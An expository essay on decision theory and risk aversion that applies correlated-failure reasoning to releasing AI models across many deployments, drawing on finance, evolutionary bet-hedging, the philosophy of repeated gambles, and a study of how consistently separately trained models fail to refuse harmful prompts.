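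Some researchers think this objection matters little in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined* looked for violations in theory and in simulations, and concluded that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications. On that view, coherence alone doesn't justify a more complicated measure. This may be right for ordinary market losses. But violations are easy to produce when each loss is rare and all-or-nothing, as it is when a flaw is either in every copy of a model or in none.

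CVaR is coherent, and so is the mean plus λ times either semideviation when λ is at most 1. Mean-standard-deviation fails only monotonicity, so using it can lead to choosing a dominated option. Mean-variance also fails monotonicity, and it fails positive homogeneity because doubling every loss quadruples its variance term.

The doubling rule is the most questionable of the four. A company that can absorb 500 failures may go bankrupt after 1,000, in which case twice the loss is much more than twice as bad. Foellmer and Weber study the wider class of convex risk measures, which need not obey the doubling rule but still reward diversification. The certainty equivalent under exponential utility belongs to this class.

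### Ranking X and Y

The table gives both models' scores, in failures, for 1,000 deployments. The last column shows how many deployments it takes for X to overtake Y.

| Criterion | X | Y | X leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 10 | never |
| Mean + 0.001 × variance | 20.02 | 19.9 | about 1,012 |
| Mean + 0.2 × standard deviation | 20.9 | 29.9 | 8 |
| Mean + absolute semideviation | 21.8 | 19.9 | never |
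| Mean + standard semideviation | 23.2 | 109 | 3 |
| 95% VaR | 28 | 0 | never |
| 95% CVaR | about 30 | 200 | 6 |
| Certainty equivalent, exponential utility with a = 0.002 | 20.0 | 31 | about 640 |

When risk is measured by the standard deviation, the ranking depends on λ. X's standard deviation is about 4.4 failures and Y's is about 99.5, so X has the lower score when λ exceeds 10/(99.5 − 4.4), or about 0.105. This threshold is well within the range where the criterion is safe for comparing these two models.

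The two semideviations rank the options differently, even though both are consistent with dominance at this weight. For a loss that cannot be negative, the absolute semideviation never exceeds the mean. With λ = 1, Y's score therefore cannot exceed 20, however tightly its failures cluster, while X's mean alone is 20. This makes the absolute semideviation unsuitable for a developer who is mainly worried about losing every deployment.

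VaR suits the problem even worse. Y's VaR is 0 at the 95% and 99% levels but 1,000 at 99.1%. The assessment of Y therefore depends on whether the chosen level is above or below the probability that the model has no flaw, which the developer probably doesn't know very well.

CVaR is much less sensitive to the chosen level. It ranks X above Y when it averages over less than about the worst 40% of cases. Above that share, the average includes so many cases in which Y causes no failures that Y ranks higher.

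X's total is almost always close to 20, so releasing X is about as bad as losing 20 deployments for certain. Releasing Y means a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Under expected utility, X is therefore the better choice if losing all 1,000 is more than about 100 times as bad as losing 20. If every failure mattered equally, it would be 50 times as bad, and Y would be better. With exponential utility and a = 0.002, it is about 157 times as bad, so X is better.

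This seems the most useful form of the question because a developer can answer it without choosing a λ or a percentile. Losing every deployment could be far more than 100 times as bad as losing 20 if, for example, customers would abandon the company or the failures would all hit one hospital system. It probably wouldn't be that much worse for a model that suggests film titles.

### Why the number of deployments matters

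A developer with a fixed attitude to risk can prefer Y for a small release and X for a large one. The variance of X's total is 0.0196N and the variance of Y's total is 0.0099N², where N is the number of deployments. Under the mean plus 0.001 × variance, the scores are

X: 0.02N + 0.0000196N

Y: 0.01N + 0.0000099N².

X and Y score equally at about 1,012 deployments. Y leads by 1.1 to 2.0 at 100 deployments, and X leads by 200 to 1,090 at 10,000. Such a reversal doesn't require complete correlation, because for any ρ above 0, the variance of the total eventually grows with N², so the variance term ends up outweighing any advantage in the mean.

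That last conclusion is too strong. At 100,000 deployments, Y's mean-variance score is 100,000, the same as that of a model that is certain to fail every time. With more deployments, the criterion ranks certain failure above a 1% chance of failure. The example with the prizes of 2 and 4 had the same defect, so we can't use mean-variance to decide whether a very large release of Y is acceptable.

The other criteria show how much of the reversal remains without the defect. Under CVaR, the reversal comes entirely from averaging. For a single deployment, X's 95% CVaR is 0.4 failures and Y's is 0.2. As N grows, X's CVaR per deployment falls, to about 0.03 at 1,000, while Y's stays at 0.2. X scores better from six deployments onward, but Y's disadvantage per deployment stays below a fixed limit. The standard deviation behaves similarly. X scores better only if λ is above about 0.18 for 10 deployments,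 or about 0.105 for 1,000. This threshold never falls below about 0.1005, so a developer whose λ is 0.1 would choose Y at any scale.

Exponential utility also penalizes large total losses disproportionately. With a = 0.002, X becomes preferable at about 640 deployments. The corresponding mean-variance criterion, with λ = 0.001, switches to X at about 1,012, because variance does not fully capture how bad the extreme case is. Exponential utility also never ranks certain failure above Y.

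If the developer cares about the share of deployments that fail, growing the release beyond a few hundred deployments hardly changes the comparison, because X already has nearly all of its advantage from averaging. If the absolute size of a disaster matters, as when failures cause deaths or exhaust a company's reserves, every further deployment of Y makes the worst case worse, so a model that was acceptable for a pilot may not be acceptable for a whole country.

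### Outcomes that multiply over time

So far, we have added losses together. But investments and animal populations grow by multiplication. An investor who loses half their money, for example, has only half as much to invest next year. In these cases, variation lowers long-run growth even if nobody dislikes risk.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, compares two family lines that both average two offspring per generation. In the first, an animal has two offspring and each of them has two more, which makes four grandchildren. In the second, an animal has three offspring and each of them has one, which makes three. The steadier line grows faster because the relevant average is the geometric mean, the constant factor per generation that would produce the same final result. It is 2 for the steady line and √3, about 1.73, for the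 other.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so over many independent rounds, the option with the highest expected logarithm of its growth factor almost certainly grows the most. If the factor R has a mean μ close to 1 and a small variance σ², then

E[ln R] ≈ (μ − 1) − σ²/2.

The penalty of half the variance comes from the approximation ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2. It resembles the penalty in the mean-variance criterion, but its weight follows from the arithmetic of growth rather than the chooser's taste. For means not close to 1, Frank approximates the geometric mean as μ − σ²/(2μ), which gives 1.75 for equally likely factors of 3 and 1.

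The approximation is reliable only when the fluctuations are small. Suppose the developer of X and Y releases a newly trained model every year, with an independent chance of the flaw each time, and loses capital in proportion to the share of deployments that fail. If a total failure would cost a fraction c of the capital, the expected log growth per year is about ln(1 − 0.02c) for X and 0.01 × ln(1 − c) for Y. With c = 0.5, Y does better, at −0.007 against −0.010. X does better once c exceeds about 0.8, and at c = 0.9 it has −0.018 against −0.023 for Y. If a total failure would cost all the capital, Y's expected log growth is minus infinity, because a bankrupt developer cannot recover. Subtracting half the variance would still favour Y in that case, at −0.015 against −0.020, because it does not account for the permanence of bankruptcy.

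### Bet-hedging in biology

Biologists had to work out which kinds of variation matter when an option has many copies. Like a model, a genotype exists in many individuals at once, and their success may or may not be correlated. Biologists call it bet-hedging when evolution favours a type with lower average success because its success varies less.

Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, separated the variation in a genotype's success into the variation of individuals and the correlations between them. If individual success has variance σ² and any two carriers have correlation ρ, the average success of a genotype with many carriers has a variance of ρσ². This is the same lower limit that applies to the average outcome of many deployments. In a large population, the long-run score is therefore

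μ − ρσ²/2,

and the independent part of individual variation carries no penalty.

In another of Frank's examples, an animal can find food in two ways, one with an average return of 1.00 and the other with 0.98. Both have a variance of 0.1, and their returns are independent. If the animal puts all its effort into the better way, its geometric mean is about 0.95. If it splits its effort 60 to 40, its average return falls to 0.992, but the variance falls to 0.052 and the geometric mean rises to about 0.966. Yet if the population is large and each animal's luck is independent of the others', natural selection favours the type that puts all its effort into the better way. Averaging over many animals already keeps the type's success steady, so splitting only lowers its mean.

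In a finite population, some independent luck remains. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, combined two earlier results by John Gillespie into one score for a population of N individuals:

μ − ρσ²/2 − (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The formula gives the mean minus half the variance when ρ = 1, and its penalty is inversely proportional to the population size N when ρ = 0. The last term has N in the denominator rather than 2N because the two competing types share the population. When each type has N/2 carriers, the penalty equals half the variance of a type's average success.

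Schreiber applies the score to plants or animals that face either a wet or a dry environment, each with probability 50%. A wet specialist has a success of 1.0 in wet conditions and 0.6 in dry ones. A dry specialist has 1.0 in dry conditions and 0.55 in wet ones. A diversified genotype produces wet specialists 75% of the time and dry specialists otherwise.

| | Wet specialist | Dry specialist | Diversified |
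|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.794 |
| Variance between individuals | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Variance between years, if all share the same weather | 0.040 | 0.051 | 0.009 |

If every individual's conditions are independent, the wet specialist scores highest at any population size because it has the highest mean and the lowest variance. If all individuals have the same weather each year and the population is very large, the wet specialist scores 0.780 and the diversified genotype 0.789. Diversification barely changes the variance between individuals, but it reduces the variance they share by making them respond differently to the same weather. In a population of 500, the diversified genotype scores highest once the correlation between individuals' environments exceeds about 0.4. The threshold is lower in larger populations, where the independent part of the variance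 contributes less to the score.

The parallel with releasing a model is close but incomplete. A genotype's success depends on its competitors. Frank shows, for example, that competition for limited resources tends to favour whichever type is rare, and he warns that the slogan that selection maximises the geometric mean "misleads as often as it helps". Growth scores also describe which types tend to spread, not what anyone should want. The economist Paul Samuelson denied that a long investment horizon is enough reason to maximise expected log growth.

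## Does repetition make risk aversion unreasonable?

Many people who would refuse a favourable bet once would take it a hundred times, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. Under the long-run argument, which generalises this reasoning, anyone who faces enough uncertain choices should ignore risk and maximise expected value each time. The argument depends on the repetitions being independent, as most of its defenders and critics state. If that condition held for a developer choosing between models X and Y for 1,000 deployments, the argument would favour Y.

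### Samuelson's bet

The modern debate goes back to 1963, when Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* described a bet he had offered some colleagues. They would call a coin toss and win $200 if they were right or lose $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel a $100 loss more than a $200 gain, but he offered to take 100 such bets.

His counter-offer is easy to understand. A single bet has an expected gain of $50 and a 50% chance of a loss. A hundred independent bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of a loss, because he would lose money only if he won 33 tosses or fewer.

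Samuelson replied that someone who maximises expected utility, as the colleague said he did, can't consistently give both answers. Suppose the colleague has committed to 99 bets and is deciding whether to add one more. If he would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the first 99 could leave him with, the hundredth lowers his expected utility. The same reasoning then rules out the ninety-ninth bet, the ninety-eighth and so on, down to the first.

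The theorem has a condition, which is that he must refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the sequence could take him to. Exponential utility can meet it, because someone with this utility function treats a bet the same way at any level of wealth. If the utility of wealth w is −e^(−aw), one of Samuelson's bets multiplies expected utility by

m = ½e^(−200a) + ½e^(100a),

and n independent bets multiply it by mⁿ. Utility is negative here, so a multiplier above 1 makes things worse. If a is above about 0.0048 per dollar, m is above 1, mⁿ is too, and the person refuses any number of bets.

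Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with subdividing them. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles the most it can lose. Insurance becomes safer for each owner when more owners share the same ships. The colleague should therefore have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together, these have the same expected gain as the single original bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. The 100 full-sized bets have a standard deviation of $1,500.

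A developer who adds deployments takes on more risks rather than dividing an existing risk into smaller shares. Even dividing one bet into 100 smaller ones reduces risk only if the tosses are independent. If one toss decides all 100, they amount to the original bet.

Samuelson also argued that being almost certain to come out ahead is not a good enough reason to accept. Always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off can produce circular preferences. Suppose option A is a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, B is doing nothing, and C is a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. Under this rule, you would choose A over B and B over C. But if A and C are independent, C does better than A 74% of the time, so you would also choose C over A.

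### When a hundred bets are better than one

The theorem depends heavily on the condition about wealth, and Samuelson warned in a footnote that the theorem might not apply to people who become more willing to bet as they get richer. The colleague's own explanation suggests another reason it might not apply. Suppose he counts every dollar below his starting point as 2.5 times as important as a dollar above it. One bet then scores ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so he refuses. Two bets score ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25, so he accepts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because after winning the first bet he would accept the second, since he would still be ahead if he lost it.

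Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, concluded that accepting a long series of good bets, each unacceptable on its own, is both consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". According to Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Ross's condition on the utility function is roughly that the pain of losses grows more slowly than any exponential function of their size.

In a long series of Samuelson's bets, each further bet lowers the probability of an overall loss by about 5%, while the largest possible loss grows by only $100. Unless the pain of losing grows exponentially with the size of the loss, the falling probability eventually outweighs the growing loss. But if the bets share a common factor, the probability of a loss may stop falling while the possible loss continues to grow.

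Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for people who become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, as economists usually assume people do. Whelan calculated how much wealth someone would need to accept various numbers of independent bets, assuming that nobody can bet more than they own. With one standard utility function (constant relative risk aversion of 2), a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven. Adding more bets therefore makes the offer less attractive to people near these thresholds.

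Ross and Whelan disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about ruin. Ross's results allow unlimited negative wealth, while in Whelan's main calculations, utility falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Someone with $1,103 who loses eleven bets has $3 left. A developer whose reserves could run out is closer to Whelan's case, and one who only counts failures is closer to Ross's.

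Whelan's calculations also suggest that the colleague's real mistake was to refuse the single bet. To be eligible for 100 bets under Whelan's rule, he would have needed more than $10,000. With that much wealth, he would have refused the 100 bets only if his relative risk aversion were above 8.5, and a single bet only if it were above 48. Even 8.5 is far above most empirical estimates. Whelan therefore thinks the most likely explanation is loss aversion, which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler also favour.

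All these results are for independent bets. In a footnote, Zhao considers the case in which a single toss decides all 100 bets, so that the bettor either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and concludes that nobody who refuses one bet would accept this. A short proof covers risk-averse people who maximise expected utility. Let f(t) be the expected utility of the bet with its stakes multiplied by t. Risk aversion makes f concave, so its slope never increases. If f is lower at 1 than at 0, its slope becomes negative before 1 and stays negative, so f is lower still at 100.

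### How people judge repeated gambles

Experiments suggest why repetition is so attractive. In one, researchers asked business graduate students to value simple gambles played once, 5 times or 50 times, and to judge how risky each was. The students understood that the standard deviation of the total grows with the number of plays, but their risk ratings were only weakly related to it. The ratings followed the chance of losing money overall, which the students overestimated.

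When independent gambles have a positive expected value, repetition lowers the chance of an overall loss, so judging risk by that chance leads people towards accepting long series. This may mislead them if the gambles share a cause. The chance of a loss then depends mainly on the common factor, and someone who assumes independence would wrongly expect repetition to reduce it.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a large majority preferred a treatment certain to save 200 people to one with a one-third chance of saving 600. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, a large majority chose the gamble. Zhao uses such cases to show that maximising expected value often conflicts with people's intuitions. But a preference that a change of wording can reverse is weak evidence about which choice is right.

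### The long-run argument in philosophy

Philosophers have mostly asked whether risk aversion is reasonable when lives are at stake. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma believes many people would choose the first, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

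Diminishing returns might explain why someone turns down a bet for money. They can't explain this choice, since the third life saved is worth as much as the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for it in another way. The theory starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

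score = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × r(P₂) + (u₃ − u₂) × r(P₃) + …

Here u₁ is the value of the worst outcome, u₂ is the value of the next worst, and P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better. For a risk-averse person, r(p) is less than p. With r(p) = p², for example, the rescue gamble scores 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than the certain rescue's score of 1.

But repetition reverses the ranking. If the same person must choose one policy for three independent cases, the gamble scores 3.09 and the alternative 3. For 100 cases, the gamble scores about 141 and the alternative 100. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, uses this kind of result to argue against Buchak's theory. If people should consider all their future choices together, as many decision theorists assume, the theory recommends roughly the same choices as the orthodox theory it was meant to replace. If they may consider each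 choice separately, Thoma argues, the theory no longer captures a steady attitude to risk.

Zhao answers the objection that hardly anyone faces the same dramatic decision 100 times by saying that the decisions in the series can differ. They can be all the uncertain choices in one person's life, or those of everyone who faces such choices. Zhao claims that almost everybody, with only extraordinarily risk-averse people disagreeing, would prefer that the option with the higher expected value be chosen every time. This claim assumes that the series is long enough, its gambles are independent and no single decision has stakes that swamp the rest.

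Preferring a series of choices doesn't by itself give someone a reason to make any particular choice in it. Zhao supplies that reason with resolute choice, the principle that a person should adopt the plan they like best and stick to it, even when they would prefer something else at the moment of decision. The main alternative is sophisticated choice, which works backwards from the last decision. A moderately risk-averse person knows they will play safe in that decision, so they may prefer to play safe in the one before it too, and so on back to the present. If so, they end up with a series of safe choices that they like less than the series of gambles they could have taken.

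Resolute choice is controversial because it requires people to follow a plan after their reasons for it seem to be gone. Zhao concedes that the argument doesn't apply to someone who first considers such a plan near the end of their life, with few decisions left.

A developer releasing a model can avoid this controversy, because one decision fixes what happens in every deployment. In this respect, the long-run argument fits a model release better than an ordinary life. But it fits worse in another respect, because the outcomes are less independent when a hidden flaw in the model is the same in every deployment. Zhao says that, for a similar reason, the argument can't be extended to uncertainty about which moral theory is true, since the true theory is the same on every occasion.

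### Wilkinson's exceptions

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, where payoffs are also independent, Wilkinson accepts that repetition pushes risk-averse people towards maximising expected value, but argues that there are many exceptions. If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse person will prefer the safer one however often the choice recurs. With exponential utility, a person's choice doesn't depend on the number of repetitions, for the reason given above. And results about the limit of infinitely many repetitions don't show that a human life contains enough repetitions for them to apply.

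In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, at 1.01 people cured compared with 1. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of people cured would prefer to gamble every time only if they faced this choice more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic utility function, it takes 5,060 repetitions.

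Wilkinson gives a much lower figure for Buchak's theory, 11 repetitions if r(p) = p². This appears to be a mistake. By the formula, 11 gambles score about 1.1, while 11 certain cures score 11. The gambles score higher only after roughly 320,000 repetitions, which strengthens Wilkinson's conclusion.

Another of Wilkinson's results, which supports the long-run argument, seems too broad. Under this result, expected utility will eventually agree with expected value as long as a person's aversion to a bet of fixed size steadily rises or steadily falls with wealth. But someone with the utility function −e^(−aw) − e^(−2aw), with a = 0.005 per dollar, becomes less averse to such bets as they get richer and would still refuse any number of Samuelson's bets. Ross's condition correctly excludes this function because the disutility it assigns to losses grows exponentially.

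The most relevant exception is for high-stakes decisions. However many small decisions a person will face, a single decision can be so large that the others don't balance it out. Wilkinson's examples include a political leader deciding whether to start a war. Thoma suggested that agreement on small gambles is enough to make a risk-averse theory redundant, but Wilkinson replies that the largest decisions are the ones a moral theory most needs to get right. Releasing model Y belongs in this category because it is one large gamble rather than 1,000 small ones.

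### The rescue case with a shared cause

Thoma's rescue case shows what happens when outcomes aren't independent. Compared with saving one person for certain, the gamble saves either two more people or one fewer, with equal probability. This is Samuelson's bet with a life in place of each $100.

Thoma supposes that someone has to set one policy for 100 independent cases. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The chance is about 0.04%, the same as the chance of losing money on Samuelson's 100 bets. Thoma concludes that insisting on the certain rescues would be unreasonably risk-averse.

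Suppose that every team attending the second kind of accident relies on the same new equipment, and nobody knows how well it works. It is equally likely to give a success rate of 80% or 20%, and the rate is the same in every case. A single rescue still has a 50% chance of success, and the expected number of people saved in 100 cases is still 150. But the actual number will be close to either 240 or 60, so the chance of saving fewer than 100 people is about one half.

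The table shows how the chance of doing worse than the certain option depends on the number of cases. The third column assumes a milder common factor, which makes the success rate either 60% or 40%.

| Number of cases | Independent, 50% each | All 60% or all 40% | All 80% or all 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 22% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 4.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | practically nil | below 0.001% | 50% |

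With the strong common factor, repetition at first barely reduces the chance of a worse result, and then the chance returns to one half. More cases only make it clearer whether the policy's total will be good or bad.

The milder common factor weakens the long-run argument much less. Even at a success rate of 40%, the gamble saves an average of 1.2 people per case, compared with one for the safe option. The gamble does worse in the long run only if the success rate can fall below one third. A common factor therefore defeats the long-run argument only if it makes the risky option worse than the safe one in some of its states.

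The correlation alone isn't enough to determine whether repetition makes risk aversion unreasonable. If the success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, the correlation between two rescues is 0.04. Equipment that has a 3.8% chance of never working and otherwise succeeds 52% of the time would produce the same correlation and the same average success rate of 50%. But with that equipment, there is a 3.8% chance of saving nobody, however many rescues are attempted.

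Even with a strong common factor, the certain rescues aren't automatically the better choice. The risky policy has a roughly even chance of saving 140 more people than the certain rescues would, or 40 fewer. The possible gain is 3.5 times the possible loss, compared with twice in a single case. Repetition has improved this ratio by averaging out the independent luck, but more repetition can't improve it much further.

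Whether someone should accept the 100 correlated gambles depends on their attitude to risk. Under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the gambles score about 102, so this person would slightly prefer them to saving 100 people for certain. With r(p) = p³, they score only about 77, and the person would choose the certain rescues at any scale. If the cases were independent, the same person would score the gambles at about 137 and accept them. A moderately risk-averse person can therefore keep refusing such gambles, however many times they are repeated, if the outcomes share a cause.

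### The user's perspective and the designer's

Thoma's larger question is whom an artificial agent, such as a self-driving car or a nursing robot, should choose for. It could act for the individual user, who might otherwise have made the decision, or for the designer or regulator, who determines the behavior of many such agents. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

Whether an agent acts for its user or its designer matters because the two face different decisions. A user may meet a dangerous situation once in a lifetime, and Thoma thinks they may reasonably be risk-averse about it. A designer decides for thousands of such situations at once. If these are independent, risk aversion in each one almost certainly leads to a worse total outcome. Thoma therefore concludes that an agent acting for the designer should be risk-neutral, while an agent acting for the user may need to be risk-averse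 or have an adjustable setting.

Thoma sees good arguments for both the users' and the designers' perspectives. It seems unfair to hold a driver responsible for a decision that makes sense only when combined with 100,000 others. Reasonable people also disagree about how much risk to take, which is a reason for companies and governments not to impose a single answer. On the other hand, designers determine the total outcome, and it would be odd for them to ignore it. Agents can't follow both perspectives when they call for different choices, which creates a difficulty for the popular view that users and designers share responsibility.

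In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane leads to about 300 deaths. Changing lanes leads to about 200, with only about a 0.7% chance that it causes more than 250. A risk-averse driver might stay in lane to avoid the risk of killing two people, but a designer who considers total deaths across all cases would have the cars change lanes.

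Suppose, though, that all the cars use the same software to judge how fast the traffic behind them is approaching, and there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw. With the flaw, changing lanes has a 0.55% chance of causing the fatal crash, and without it, 0.05%. The average risk for each car is still 0.1%, but the designer now faces a 90% chance of about 100 deaths and a 10% chance of about 1,100. The expected total is still 200, but a policy that looked almost certain to save lives now has a 10% chance of causing nearly four times as many deaths as staying in lane.

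Shared flaws can thus reverse Thoma's contrast. The correlation between cars makes no difference to the user of one car, but the designer has to worry about a very bad total, and so may have more reason to be cautious than any user does. Likewise, a developer choosing between X and Y for all 1,000 deployments may have more reason to be cautious than a customer who needs only one copy.

Thoma's examples also assume that the agent assigns precise probabilities to the outcomes. In practice, these probabilities are estimated by software that all the agents may share. Whether a particular driver is speeding may be independent of what happens on other roads, but if the software underestimates speed in the rain, it will do so in every car. Agents instructed to maximise expected value will then repeat the same wrong choice many times because of a single estimation error.

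None of this shows that designers should generally make their agents risk-averse. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality still looks strong where the remaining uncertainty is independent from case to case. A designer could reasonably apply that argument to ordinary variation in traffic and still be cautious about errors that every car would share.

### Risk neutrality from evidence about others

A final argument for risk neutrality is meant to apply even to someone who makes a single decision. Wilkinson (2022), in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, starts from evidential decision theory, under which people should judge an option by what they would expect to happen given that they chose it. Under causal decision theory, they should instead consider only what the choice would cause.

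Newcomb's problem is the standard example that separates evidential from causal decision theory. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take an open box containing $1,000. Taking only the closed box doesn't change what is in it, but it is strong evidence that the money is there. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

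Wilkinson points out that the universe probably contains a vast number of other decision-makers who resemble us and face similar moral choices. If you choose a gamble, that is evidence that many of them do too. On moral views that add up value wherever it occurs, the results of their choices matter as much as yours. An evidentialist should therefore compare a huge number of gambles with a huge number of safe options, so the long-run argument applies again even if nobody repeats a decision.

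With a finite number of decision-makers, Wilkinson's earlier exceptions remain. But several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite. The totals may then be infinite too, so Wilkinson compares them inside an expanding sphere. One outcome is better than another if, from any starting point, its total inside the sphere is higher at every sufficiently large radius. If all the gambles are independent, the option with the higher expected value produces the better outcome with probability 1. Even a very risk-averse person should then choose it, because the risk of a worse outcome is zero.

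Wilkinson recognises that the outcomes may depend on one another. In a choice between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, the gamble working for you may be evidence that it works for others. Wilkinson answers that the law of large numbers still holds for dependent outcomes if their variance is bounded and the correlation between them fades to zero as the decision-makers get further apart. Wilkinson finds it plausible that the correlation fades this way, because what happens to us should be weaker evidence about what happens in more distant places.

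In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the correlations would probably not fade. An infinite universe should contain infinitely many people in nearly identical situations. Their outcomes may also depend on facts that are the same everywhere, such as what consciousness requires or how hard it is to align AI with human values. Considering only a subset of decision-makers whose outcomes are nearly independent would leave out infinitely many others. The reader still thought the argument gave some reason to be less risk-averse, but did not say how much.

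The objection seems right. Distance makes local conditions such as the weather independent, but it has no effect on an unknown fact that holds everywhere. If the rescue gamble has a success rate of either 80% or 20% throughout the universe, the average will almost certainly be either 2.4 or 0.6 lives saved per decision, and nobody knows which. Adding more decision-makers, even infinitely many, doesn't guarantee an average of 1.5. The evidentialist still faces a single bet on the unknown fact, and the argument doesn't require them to be neutral about its risk.

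## How far AI models share flaws

To apply any of these criteria to AI models, a developer needs a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between two deployments of the same option. Few researchers have measured ρ directly. Most have instead measured how often two models fail on the same inputs, which can give a very different value.

### Agreement between models and correlation between deployments

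Let q(x) be the probability that a finished model fails on prompt x. The model's failure rate, Q, is the average of q(x) over the prompts users send. Two models agree closely if q(x) is high for the same prompts in both. The usual measure of this agreement is the correlation, r, between their values of q(x) across prompts.

Suppose model A always fails on 10 of 1,000 equally common prompts and never on the rest, and model B also fails on 10. Then r is 1 if both models fail on the same 10 prompts and about 0 if they share none. Suppose also that one training recipe could have produced either model, and that each of the 1,000 deployments receives its own random prompt. The failure rate is 1% whichever model the developer gets, so the failures are independent and ρ is 0, whatever r is.

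When deployments receive separate prompts, ρ is Var(Q) / (p(1 − p)), as in the hidden-rate models. It therefore depends only on how much the failure rate varies among the models that the choice could have produced.

Agreement starts to matter when all deployments receive the same prompt, for example because a jailbreak spreads online or because every agent reads the same news report. If the prompt is one of A's ten, all copies of A fail, and otherwise none do. A then behaves exactly like model Y, with a 1% chance of 1,000 failures. In general, the covariance between two copies that receive the same prompt is the variance of q(x) across prompts. If one of the two deployments runs B instead, the covariance is

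r × s₁ × s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of q(x) for the two models. If these are equal, r is the share of the covariance that remains after the switch.

Measuring r requires two models and enough repeated answers to estimate each q(x). Measuring ρ for separate prompts requires the failure rates of many models trained with the same recipe, which is expensive because each model needs its own training run. For shared prompts, we would also need to know how often one prompt reaches many deployments, which laboratory tests can't measure.

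Agreement also gives no information about a flaw like Y's. If a model fails on every prompt, q(x) doesn't vary, so its agreement with other models is undefined.

### Repeated runs of the same recipe

Chang and colleagues come closest to supplying the data for both quantities. They used 25 recipes that differed only in the text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They ran each recipe three times, and for every run they did post-training, the shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, with two different seeds. This produced 150 models, each with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

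They then estimated how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful prompts. The agreement figures below are averages, corrected for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. In the last column, a prompt is reliable if a model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Agreement r | Chance that a reliable prompt for one is reliable for the other |
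|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop in agreement comes with a new pretraining run. Also changing the pretraining text lowers it by only another 0.03. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The researchers found a similar gap between the first two rows in smaller models, with different safety data, and when they labelled a sample of responses by hand.

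The gap depends on whether two models descend from the same finished run. The choice of seed doesn't seem to explain it, since models from runs that shared only their starting values, or only the order of their training data, agreed no more than models from runs that shared neither. From each model's pattern of failures, the researchers matched every model to its pretraining run among all 75, and 50 random prompts were enough to do so 98% of the time. Matching models to their recipe succeeded in only 24 of 50 attempts.

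An agreement of about 0.8 between separate runs is still high, partly because nearly all models fail on some prompts and almost none fail on others. When the researchers removed the effect of this general difficulty on a subset of the prompts, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models fail, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. But they suggest that a developer who wants fewer failures should look at the data first, even though the data have little influence on which prompts cause the failures.

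### What these figures imply for ρ

The study doesn't report ρ, but we can work it out for deployments that each receive their own random prompt from the test set. The models failed on 52.8% of prompts on average, and a single model's rate typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average of its recipe. For a developer who has settled on a recipe but not yet trained the model, this gives

ρ = 0.0344² / (0.528 × 0.472) ≈ 0.005.

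The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so ρ is about 0.01 for someone who doesn't know the recipe either.

With a ρ of 0.005, 1,000 deployments have an effective number of about 170. The share that fails has a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the deployments were independent. Even a million deployments would be equivalent to only about 210 independent ones.

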